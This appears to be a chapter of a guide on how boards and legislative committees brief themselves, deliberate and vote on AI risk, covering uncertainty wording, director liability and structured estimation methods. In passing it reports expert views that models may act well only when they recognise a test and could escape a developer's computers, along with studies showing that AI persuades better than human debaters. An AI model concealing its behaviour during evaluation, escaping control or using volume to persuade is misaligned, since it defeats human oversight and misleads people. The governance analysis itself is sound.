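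It is also hard to say which standard is "the strictest", because the rules differ in kind as well as degree. New York City requires a bias audit of hiring tools, the EU will require software that people can oversee, and China requires chatbots to block content that is legal elsewhere. A developer that applied China's content rules worldwide would meet a strict standard but make its product worse for users outside China, so it would do better to add a filter only in China.

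Most companies will probably want a common core of compliance work, with additions for local laws. The core should include whatever is hardest to add later. A company can write a missing report in a few weeks, but it can't easily reconstruct training data records or failure logs it never kept. The company should also note which law each part of the core is for. A company that had done this when preparing for Colorado's 2024 law could have quickly seen which work the milder replacement made unnecessary and which parts its customers elsewhere still needed.

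## Preparing the information decision-makers rely on

Most directors and legislators read a few pages written by their staff rather than the surveys, statutes and test reports themselves, and they rarely notice what those pages leave out. A committee can compare two experts' views carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion because its briefing misstated what one of them predicted.

### A poor paragraph and a better one

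Lind, the former model tester, and Doyle, the professor of computer security, gave evidence to a committee that is considering compulsory outside tests for new models. Suppose its staff summarise the evidence like this:

> Experts warn that AI is likely to escape human control, although some disagree. The best models now score almost 100% on tests that people find easy, and the UN says safeguards can't keep up. The committee should support the bill.

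Each of these statements has some basis, but a member who relied on them would be badly informed. The "experts" are one witness, who gave a figure of 20%, which most people wouldn't call likely. The score of almost 100% came from one of two ways of running the same test, and the other gave 62.7%. A UN panel did warn about safeguards, but it didn't assess this bill. The recommendation makes sense only if outside tests would help, and the paragraph contains no discussion of whether they would.

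A fairer version takes about half a page:

> The committee must decide by 12 November 2026 whether to recommend compulsory outside tests. Staff asked two witnesses how likely people are to lose control of an AI system permanently by 2040 if the law doesn't change. On 14 October, Lind said 20% and Doyle said 1%. Two witnesses can't show what the whole field thinks. They differ most over whether a dangerous model could get out of its developer's computers, which Lind puts at 80% and Doyle at 25%. Doyle's best argument is that an escaped model would need many specialised chips, which their owners could switch off. Lind replies that it could rent a little computing power from each of many companies. Lind's best argument is that a model may behave well whenever it recognises a test. Doyle has not answered this. Donors who worry about AI fund Lind's employer, and AI companies fund a third of Doyle's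 laboratory. The person who wrote this note worked for the bill's sponsor until 2025. Staff recommend the bill because they think the tests are worth their cost even if Doyle's 1% is right. They would withdraw this advice if outside testers failed to find dangerous behaviour that someone had planted in a model.

The second version gives the decision, the exact question, the range of estimates, the reason for the gap, each side's best argument and the reply to it, the interests involved, the dates, and what would change the advice. Unlike the first version, it also shows that although Lind is the more worried witness, her best argument partly counts against the bill, because a model that recognises its developer's tests might recognise an outsider's too.

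Before the paper goes out, staff should ask both witnesses to check the description of their views and correct any errors. No experiment seems to have tested whether committees decide better with papers like this one, but there is evidence for some parts of the format, especially the use of numbers.

### Words, numbers and trust

In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, had meant a chance of about 65%. The colleagues who had approved the phrase had different forecasts in mind. When Kent asked them what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

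The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, tries to prevent this by defining its terms. "Likely" means a probability above 66%, and "very likely" means above 90%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 people sentences from the panel's reports. On average, they took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations also varied widely, partly according to their views on climate change. Two camps on a board could therefore interpret the same "likely" differently without realizing it.

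*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) reports the same drift towards 50% in 24 countries and 17 languages. Printing the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (more than 90%)", brought people's readings closer to the intended meaning and to one another. This worked better than giving them the panel's definitions separately, so a glossary at the back of a briefing isn't enough.

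Staff may fear that a board will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly. Most of that fall came from verbal statements that a figure was uncertain, and numerical ranges reduced trust very little.

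Those experiments were about facts such as migration figures, where one source gives an estimate and a margin around it. Disagreement between two experts who say 1% and 20% is a harder case, because Smithson found that open conflict between sources makes them seem less credible. Staff should still report the conflict, even if the board then trusts both experts a little less, because a single agreed range would hide the question they disagree about.

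### Reports that summarise the science

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough summary of research on advanced AI. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report makes no policy recommendations. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* describes its procedures, under which it should acknowledge where and why experts disagree.

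The chapter on loss of control follows that rule. Some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe the outcome could be. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to three questions: what AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against people, and what access people will give them. A briefing could use those questions almost unchanged to explain why two estimates differ. But the chapter includes neither a probability nor a count of the experts who hold each view, so staff have to get those from surveys.

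The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on July 1, 2026. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and are independent of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Maria Ressa, a co-chair, said the panel included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). A legislator can therefore be fairly confident that the report's findings are not fringe views. But a danger that gets little coverage in the report isn't necessarily small, since the members may have disagreed about it.

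Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticises the panel for smoothing over its disagreements and noting only that "no member endorses every point". The article also wants each member to itemise their interests, though it says it has no evidence that anyone has captured the panel. Both complaints are reasonable. The *International AI Safety Report* tells readers more about where experts disagree.

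Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, so a briefing that cites both should not present them as independent confirmations. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he argued that an international agreement is in countries' rational interest, but he was speaking as a researcher, not as the report's chair. Staff who quote him should say which role he spoke in.

### A proposal for consensus statements

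Summarising researchers' views is different from bringing them to agreement. Writing before the UN panel existed, Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that nobody was building such agreement on AI policy, and that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should. He takes the IPCC as his model. Its working groups meet repeatedly and look for reasoned agreement instead of voting. If they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in defined terms and may set out alternative interpretations.

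He suggests starting with inexpensive trials: a year-round working group, a category for papers that compare scientists' views or conflicting evidence, and debates with a survey before and after. He also picks two narrow topics. The first is which tests of AI models deserve trust, which matters because the EU's AI Act requires some developers to use state-of-the-art tests without settling which tests qualify. The second is whether laws should use a threshold for the amount of computing used in training to decide which models they cover. Researchers disagree about this, though the EU, California, New York and Illinois all use such thresholds.

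One objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani replies that climate scientists did too, and that people with opposite priorities can still agree on the need for better measurement. The conference also depends heavily on funding from AI companies, a problem he thinks conflict-of-interest rules can address. Those rules may not be enough for a statement on thresholds, which could determine which sponsors a law covers.

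The IPCC's pace would also be far too slow, since it has produced six full reports in 37 years. Critics also say that the IPCC plays down extreme outcomes because it seeks consensus, and extreme outcomes are the subject on which AI experts disagree most. Consensus statements would therefore be most useful to a legislator on questions like the two that Bommasani chose. If NeurIPS ever published one that didn't mention extinction, the omission should not reassure her.

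### Sources closer to the events

Summaries depend on other people's tests, incidents and surveys, and a briefing on one company or one law will often cite these directly.

| Source | What it can establish | What it can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| System card, a document that a developer publishes about a new model | Which tests the company ran and what it reports finding | That the tests would have caught a dangerous model |
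| Outside evaluator, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Whether somebody other than the developer gets the same result | Anything the developer didn't let it examine |
| Incident report | That a failure can happen outside a laboratory | How often it happens, because companies don't report every case |
| Law firm's note | What a statute requires, with sections that staff can look up | Whether the law works |
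| Consultancy's survey | What its respondents said | What other directors think, or that they need a consultant |

System cards and outside tests are both subject to what Bengio and colleagues call an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use. Anyone preparing a briefing should therefore write "the company's tests found no sign of X" rather than "the model can't do X".

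Law firms also write about matters other than law. For example, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarizes the report competently but adds no evidence. A briefing that cites the report, the law firm's summary and a newspaper article about the report still relies on a single source.

### How quickly a briefing ages

ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models in unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best leading AI model scored 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on July 24, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on September 3, as the foundation reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A briefing that used the March result to show how far AI lagged behind people would have been badly out of date by September.

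Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day, when the foundation ran it using software with features that OpenAI had designed to help the model manage long tasks. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard software and is the fairer figure to compare with other models. Anyone reporting a test score should therefore give the test conditions as well as the date.

Forecasts can go out of date even sooner. In late 2025 the median expert in the LEAP survey predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems in a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.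 The experts were clearly too cautious, but a briefing that described this as "five years of progress in a few weeks" would have exaggerated.

The *International AI Safety Report* came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025. According to the report, AI-written content was as persuasive as human writing in experiments, but by June a study had found AI more persuasive than expert debaters. The report also concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control. The July attack on Hugging Face fell far short of a permanent loss of control, so it doesn't refute that conclusion, but a board should know that the report predates the attack.

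The report's editors think one edition a year is too few. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced the first of two updates between the 2025 and 2026 editions. The second followed in November 2025, and the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025) reproduces it. According to its *Preliminary Report*, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also plans short papers on fast-moving topics before its next annual report, which will inform a meeting in May 2027.

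A board can't recheck every fact weekly, but it can set a review interval for each kind of fact. The intervals below are a judgement based on the examples above, and nobody has tested them.

| Kind of fact | When to check it again |
|---|---|
| What AI systems can or can't do, including test scores | When the papers go out, on the day of the vote, and monthly while the decision stays open |
| Incidents, and models that a company has withdrawn | The same, and at once if a tripwire goes off |
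| Bills, start dates and court cases | Monthly, and a week before any deadline |
| Experts' estimates | When a survey publishes new results, and at least every six months |
| Summaries such as the *International AI Safety Report* | Every three months, for updates |

Staff should record both when researchers collected the evidence and when they published it, because the dates can be almost two years apart, as they were in the latest AI Impacts survey.

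### AI assistants as briefing tools

AI assistants can summarise a 200-page report in a minute, which will tempt busy staff to use them, but published tests of their summaries have had discouraging results. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared thousands of AI summaries with the original texts. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the researchers had, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. The odds of overgeneralisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human ones. The published tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

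Leaving out the condition attached to a forecast is especially harmful in a briefing on AI risk. "Williams puts the risk at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown" can easily become "Williams puts the risk at 70%", which is plausible but wrong. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, including problems with sources in 31% and major factual errors in 20%. Broadcasters compete with AI assistants for readers, so the journalists may have judged the answers strictly.

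The best human forecasters still outperformed AI in early 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports their lead on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasts. On market questions, one group in the test, superforecasters had an error score of 0.40 and the best AI system 0.59. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has reason to stress their lead. The median superforecaster in LEAP expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028, but many respondents thought that would prove little, partly because the human scores date from 2024 and many of the questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps AI most.

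An AI assistant's probability estimate could therefore be a useful extra opinion on a question that has plenty of data and will be settled soon. Its P(doom) is worth very little, since it probably repeats the published surveys.

Persuasion is a more serious concern. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far people in the UK agreed with a policy before and after a written chat in which an AI or a human tried to persuade them. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points out of 100, compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did, again compared with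 an unrelated chat.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much of what it said was false.

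A director who asks an AI for a neutral summary is in a different position from the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, where the AI was told to persuade. Those participants were also online volunteers with no staff to check anything for them. The effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. But a committee often votes within days of reading its papers, and lobbyists can use the same systems to write to it. The committee can protect itself a little by giving both sides the same short word limit and asking for a source for every factual claim. This should remove much of the advantage of submitting more material, though nobody has tested it on a committee.

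### Checks that need no expertise

A non-specialist with an internet connection can find many of the errors described above in an hour or two, though she can't judge whether a safety test was well designed.

- Open the source of every claim that the decision depends on, and find the sentence that supports it. Use the full report, since even a good summary can drop a caveat. According to Good Judgment, the Forecasting Research Institute's blog post on the 2028 forecast left out the passage explaining why many forecasters thought it would mean little.
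- Compare the outcome, the deadline and any "if" in the briefing with the original, because these are what summaries most often lose.
- Follow each figure back to whoever collected it. If two articles lead to the same survey, count them as one source.
- Ask an AI assistant for the opposite case in a new conversation, with the same word limit. If it is just as convincing, the fluency of the first answer was no guide to the truth.

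Staff can check a random sample of the remaining claims, but it has to be fairly large. Suppose a briefing contains 40 factual claims and four are false. If staff check ten at random, they have a 30% chance of finding none of the false ones. If they check 20, the chance falls to about 5%. A single error in the sample is a good reason to check the rest before the briefing goes to the board.

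## Running the discussion and the vote

Directors can discuss accurate papers badly and vote for the wrong thing. Company law's minimum standard for this work mostly concerns whether directors made an honest effort, so a board that meets it may still judge an AI dispute poorly.

### Directors' legal duties in Delaware

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Their directors have a duty of oversight, often called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026) explains that shareholders can sue if the directors utterly failed to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. The shareholders must also show bad faith, so even gross negligence isn't enough.

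In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company, after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company with one product, yet the board had no committee for it, no process for managers to report on it and no discussion of it in the minutes. The directors pointed out that government inspectors regularly visited the factories, but the court replied that complying with regulations didn't show that the board itself monitored safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019). A court might well reason the same way about a frontier developer whose board filed every document California requires but never discussed whether its models were safe.

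Such claims rarely reach trial. The Blue Bell trial ended only in late March 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said the directors would very probably win.

A suit against Boeing's directors shows how much leeway the law gives boards. In January 2024 a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 because workers had removed its bolts and never put them back. Shareholders accused the directors of ignoring dozens of red flags, but the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in August 2026 (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, 2026). After two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, the board had created a safety committee of independent directors, and managers presented safety risks at every board meeting (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision*,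 2026). The shareholders filled 95 pages with warnings from such reports, but the court refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

One of those warnings was that workers were certifying steps they hadn't completed properly. In 2023, managers told the board that the problem was about the same as in 2021 and that their efforts had not yet meaningfully reduced it. The court didn't count the problem as a red flag because managers were still working on it, according to the opinion published by Delaware Courts. A board can therefore meet its legal duty while a serious problem continues for years.

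Some suits against directors do go forward. An earlier suit over safety at Boeing survived dismissal and ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026). In early 2026 the same court let shareholders pursue claims against some directors and officers of eXp World Holdings over their response to reports of sexual misconduct (Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026)).

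Under the Boeing opinion, directors also have wide discretion over business risk, but none to break the law knowingly. A hospital board that misjudges how likely an AI agent is to leak patient records has probably made a business mistake. Its directors would be at far greater risk of liability if they ignored repeated warnings that the agent was already breaking privacy law.

Directors can also rely on other people's expertise. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, or from an outside adviser whom the company chose with reasonable care. She must reasonably believe that the subject is within the adviser's competence. She doesn't have to investigate the advice herself, but she isn't acting in good faith if she relies on advice she has learned is wrong, or accepts only favourable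 advice and rejects the rest (CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (2018)). A board that kept hiring sceptics until one gave a low enough estimate would be misleading itself and taking a legal risk.

Courts have hardly begun to apply these rules to AI. By May 14, 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, 2026). That year's AI rulings were mostly about what companies had told investors. In one, Delaware's senior Chancery judge signalled that false claims about what an AI product can do may be fraud, not mere hype (Bloomberg Law, *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case*, 2026). In November, shareholders sued Alphabet's directors in a federal court in California for allegedly ignoring red flags about training AI on other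 people's work and voices (Eslinger, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*, 2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

### A stricter standard in Australia

Australian directors must act with reasonable care and diligence, so the regulator, ASIC, can win a case without proving bad faith. ASIC sued the whole former board of Star Entertainment, a casino company, over money-laundering risks. In March 2026 the Federal Court found that the former chief executive and the former chief legal officer had breached their duties, partly by failing to tell the board what they knew. The court cleared all seven non-executive directors, and ASIC decided not to appeal, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). But LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports that the non-executive directors narrowly avoided liability and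 that the court sharply criticised them for too little scrutiny.

Australian directors may rely on what managers tell them without checking it until a red flag appears (Mallesons' *Section 180 in action*). Having too much to read is no excuse. When Star's directors argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to review hundreds of pages before each meeting, the judge replied that a board can and must control the information it receives. Minutes showing how directors questioned managers can help prove that the directors did their job (Linwood 2026, *Star Entertainment Group judgment*).

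*The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) explains that the judge thought AI might help directors with the volume of papers, if they use it openly and under a formal policy. Few boards are ready for that, since only 6% of the American directors in Diligent's survey reported having such a policy.

Neither country's general duty requires a board to predict correctly, hear from a dissenting expert or write down a probability. A board that wants to hear dissent or record probabilities has to arrange this itself.

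### An AI specialist, a trained board or outside advisers

Corporate Board Member's *5 Reasons Your Board Doesn't Need An AI Specialist* argues that specialists are often too narrow to connect the technology to the business. It recommends workshops for the whole board, outside advisers, and a chief executive who is personally accountable for AI. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't compare boards that have specialists with boards that don't.

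The best argument for having a specialist in the room is that she knows enough to ask a second question when a manager gives an evasive answer. Some indirect evidence comes from finance, where researchers have found that companies with a financial expert on the audit committee have to correct their accounts less often, though well-run companies may simply be more likely to appoint one. Accounting also has standards that most experts accept.

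Specialists disagree about AI risk, and this is the main problem with appointing a single specialist to judge it. A board would get very different advice from someone like Lind, the former model tester, than from someone like Doyle, the security professor. The other directors would probably defer to their colleague, so the board would in effect settle the dispute by choosing whom to appoint. Appointing a single specialist is safer for questions on which specialists mostly agree, such as whether a supplier has tested its product competently.

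Training everyone avoids that problem, but it can't make directors experts. In forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, about an hour of training in probability made volunteers 6–11% more accurate than an untrained group. The training covered reasoning rather than the subjects of the forecasts, so a board might gain more from practising estimates than from a lecture on neural networks.

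An outside adviser can answer one narrow question and then leave. The board, rather than the chief executive, should choose her and receive her report, because managers could otherwise pick someone who agrees with them. She will also have some incentive to find more work for herself.

Someone still has to be responsible for AI between meetings. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post that described the "clueless board" recommends dividing the subject among existing committees, with the risk committee handling controls and the audit committee handling the accuracy of disclosures. It cites a 2025 NACD finding that only 27% of boards had formally added AI to their committees' charters. A sensible default, though nobody has tested the combination, is to give the whole board a little training, divide the routine work among committees and, when a major decision depends on a disputed forecast, hire two advisers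 who disagree.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board had more AI expertise than almost any other board. Its six members included Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy. On November 17, 2023, four of the six voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and the board announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and within five days the company agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who dismissed him left the board.

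The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the directors had acted within their authority after a breakdown of trust, and the dismissal didn't arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The summary also criticised the process because the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and hadn't expected their decision to destabilise the company.

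The participants dispute much of the rest. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman repeatedly gave directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman disagreed with her recollection, and the new chair pointed to the law firm's findings. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said much of the evidence he gave the other directors came from one executive, Mira Murati, and that he hadn't checked some of it with the people involved.

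An outsider can't tell from this whether Altman misled the board. But by either account, the directors had no reliable way to check what managers told them. If Toner is right, they missed important facts for months, and if Altman is right, they dismissed him on partial and second-hand evidence. AI expertise didn't protect them against either problem, because they needed to know what was happening inside their own company.

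The board of Market Basket, an American supermarket chain, handled a similar conflict differently. The chief executive resisted the board's oversight and requests for information. The directors engaged with him at length and documented their concerns before dismissing him, and in April 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld their decision (Mondaq's *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance In CEO Removal*). The directors were able to explain what they had done, though the court decided only whether they had acted lawfully, not whether the dismissal was wise.

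A board that oversees AI should therefore have sources of information that its chief executive doesn't control. For example, the head of safety could meet the independent directors alone every quarter, and the board could have its own budget for advisers. The board committee that the White House Accord calls for could be another source, provided its outside auditor can see what the engineers see.

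### Estimating before talking

Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Psychologists study this by giving some facts to every member of a group and others to only one member. The group can find the best option only by combining these facts. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 such studies in 2012, covering 3,189 groups, and found that groups whose information was split among members were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. For example, a director who once ran a hospital's records department may know why a plan will fail but never mention it because the board is discussing the share price.

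People also move towards each other's estimates without getting closer to the truth. Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich the same factual questions several times. Students who could see the others' answers moved closer together and grew more confident, but the group became no more accurate. If directors write down their estimates before anyone speaks, the secretary can at least see how far apart the estimates were at the start.

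Discussion can still help after that. At a public event in Buenos Aires, Navajas and colleagues had 5,180 people answer general-knowledge questions alone, then some discussed them in groups of five. The average of the answers agreed on by just four groups was more accurate than the average of everyone's first answers. Those questions had known answers, which a board's questions rarely have.

The Delphi method keeps estimates anonymous throughout, and a board's secretary can run it by email in a week. Researchers have used it to survey specialists on 24 AI risks. In a review by Rowe and Wright, Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and about equal in two. They were also more accurate than the simple average of people's first estimates in 12 of 16 studies. These counts suggest that the method usually improves accuracy, but they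 don't measure the size of the improvement.

The IDEA protocol, which researchers in Melbourne developed, adds a conversation to this. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each person studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible figure, a highest and a best estimate.
2. A facilitator shows all the figures without names, and the group discusses why they differ and whether everyone understood the question in the same way.
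3. Each person privately gives a second set of figures.
4. The facilitator averages the second set. Nobody has to agree with the result.

In one test, 76 people predicted 13 measurements about the Great Barrier Reef. Their second estimates were generally more accurate than their first, and the group averages were more accurate than a typical member's estimates. IDEA is probably more useful than Delphi for a board, because directors meet anyway and many of their disagreements will turn out to be about wording.

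### Making disagreement useful

Boards sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a proposal, whatever her own view. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, a person who really disagreed prompted more original thinking than someone playing the part. People may discount an objection when they know the speaker doesn't mean it. A chair should first look for a director or employee who opposes the plan, and assign the role only if nobody does.

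Another technique is the premortem, in which the chair asks everyone to imagine that a year has passed and the plan has failed badly. Each person writes down why, alone, and then the group reads out the reasons one at a time. Consultants often claim that this makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The 1989 experiment behind the claim found that people listed more reasons when they imagined an event had already happened, but it didn't test whether the reasons were right. In a later experiment, 178 students reviewed a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons did. Lower confidence helps only if people were overconfident to begin with, as OpenAI's directors apparently were about how staff would react.

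Boards usually hear opposing experts separately, so neither has to answer the other. Some Australian courts, and sometimes English ones, question them together instead, a practice lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet without lawyers and write a joint list of what they agree on and where they differ, with reasons. They then give evidence side by side as the judge goes through the disagreements in order, and they can question each other before the lawyers question them.

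The evidence for hot-tubbing comes mostly from pilots and surveys in which judges and lawyers report that it saves time and clarifies the dispute. It is much harder to establish whether hot-tubbing leads to more correct judgments, because usually nobody knows the right answer. It may also favour the more assertive expert. Boards can reduce that advantage by having each expert first summarise the other's view fairly, as participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk had to do.

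### What citizens' panels on AI have produced

Legislators can also put questions about values to ordinary people after giving them time to learn. Organisers choose participants at random or to match the population, give them balanced written material and let them question experts.

| Panel | Who took part | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| English citizens' juries, 2019 | Two juries of 18 people, five days each | In medicine, accuracy matters more than an explanation; in hiring and criminal justice, people should get an explanation |
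| Stanford University and Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, online | Chatbots may act like humans if users know they are talking to AI |
| Belgium, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot, over three weekends | Recommendations to the government on EU policy for AI |
| Stanford University with several technology companies, 2025 | People in the United States and India, online | AI agents need more safeguards, such as a person's approval, in medicine and finance |

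These conclusions make finer distinctions than a yes-or-no poll on regulation. The juries in particular distinguished between uses of AI in a way that many AI laws also do. But nearly all the questions were about everyday uses of AI, so the panels offer little guidance on how much extinction risk a country should accept.

Opinions changed, though often only slightly. Meta, which develops AI, paid for the 2023 forum, where the share of Americans who thought AI had a positive effect rose from about half to a little over half. The Harvard audience that heard Nate Soares became more worried. The two groups differed in many ways, but the choice of briefing and speakers probably made some difference, so a legislator should ask who chose them.

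None of these panels' recommendations were binding. The juries fairly clearly influenced the UK's data protection regulator, which used their findings in its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions. It is less clear what Meta or the Belgian government did differently because of their panels. Panels have more effect when politicians promise beforehand to respond. For example, the Irish parliament committed in advance to considering the recommendations of its citizens' assembly on abortion, and a referendum followed in 2018.

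### When discussion makes people more extreme

Other groups become more extreme after a discussion. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie recruited about 60 people from two Colorado cities, one mostly liberal and one mostly conservative. They put people from the same city in groups of about six to discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex partnerships. The liberal groups became more liberal, and most of the conservative groups became more conservative. Members of the same group also disagreed less afterwards, even when they answered anonymously.

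In an experiment with about 500 mock juries, discussion also raised large damages awards. In 27% of the juries, the final award matched or exceeded the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand. Similarly, a board that starts out worried about AI could end up more worried than its most anxious director was at the start, and a relaxed board could become complacent.

By contrast, when more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing national policy in 2019, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on the most divisive proposals. A comparison group that didn't take part showed no such change. The organisers mixed people of different views, provided balanced papers and trained moderators, and collected opinions by private questionnaire instead of asking for a common verdict. Nobody knows which of these features mattered most.

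Most boards are more like the Colorado groups. Their members often have similar careers, know each other well and have to reach a decision. A chair can't change that quickly, but she can bring in an expert who disagrees with the majority and collect estimates privately.

### An agenda for one meeting

Suppose the hospital group's AI agents now read patient records in one department. Managers want to extend them to 12 more, which would save $6 million a year. The danger is again a data breach that would cost $500 million. The extension is worthwhile if it raises the yearly chance of a breach by less than 6/500, or 1.2 percentage points. One adviser says it would add 0.2 points and the other says 3. If the first is right, the group would gain $5 million a year on average, but if the second is right, it would lose $9 million.

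A week before the meeting, the seven directors receive a briefing that sets out both advisers' reasons and interests. Each director privately sends the secretary their lowest, highest and best estimates of the added risk. The advisers send a joint list of what they agree and disagree about.

| Minutes | What happens | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | State the decision, the options and the 1.2-point break-even, without giving an opinion | Chair |
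| 5–15 | Show the directors' estimates without names; check that everyone means the same event | Secretary |
| 15–45 | Question both advisers together, starting with their largest disagreement | A director with no stake in the project |
| 45–55 | Discuss the evidence without managers or advisers; the chair speaks last | Chair |
| 55–65 | Imagine that the extension has failed, and write down why before anyone speaks | Secretary |
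| 65–70 | Give second estimates privately | Secretary |
| 70–85 | Compare the options and vote | Chair |
| 85–90 | Name the tripwires, the person who watches them and the review date | Chair |

The first best estimates are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 20 points. Their mean is 3.9, mostly because the director who estimated 20 had counted every record that reaches the wrong doctor, which is far more common than a $500 million breach. The second estimates are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Their median is 1 and their mean is 1.4, so the board's answer depends on which average it uses.

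The directors therefore look for an option that doesn't depend on it. They could extend the agents to three departments for six months. If the risk grows in proportion to the number of departments and the length of the trial, the trial's expected result would be a gain of about $0.6 million using the first adviser's figure, or a loss of about $1.1 million using the second's. That loss would be a modest price for finding out how often the agents try to open records they shouldn't. The board votes five to two for the trial.

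### The decision record

The minutes should let someone who wasn't there understand the decision and later judge whether it was reasonable. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) likewise advises boards to record at the time how they engaged with the risks that managers reported.

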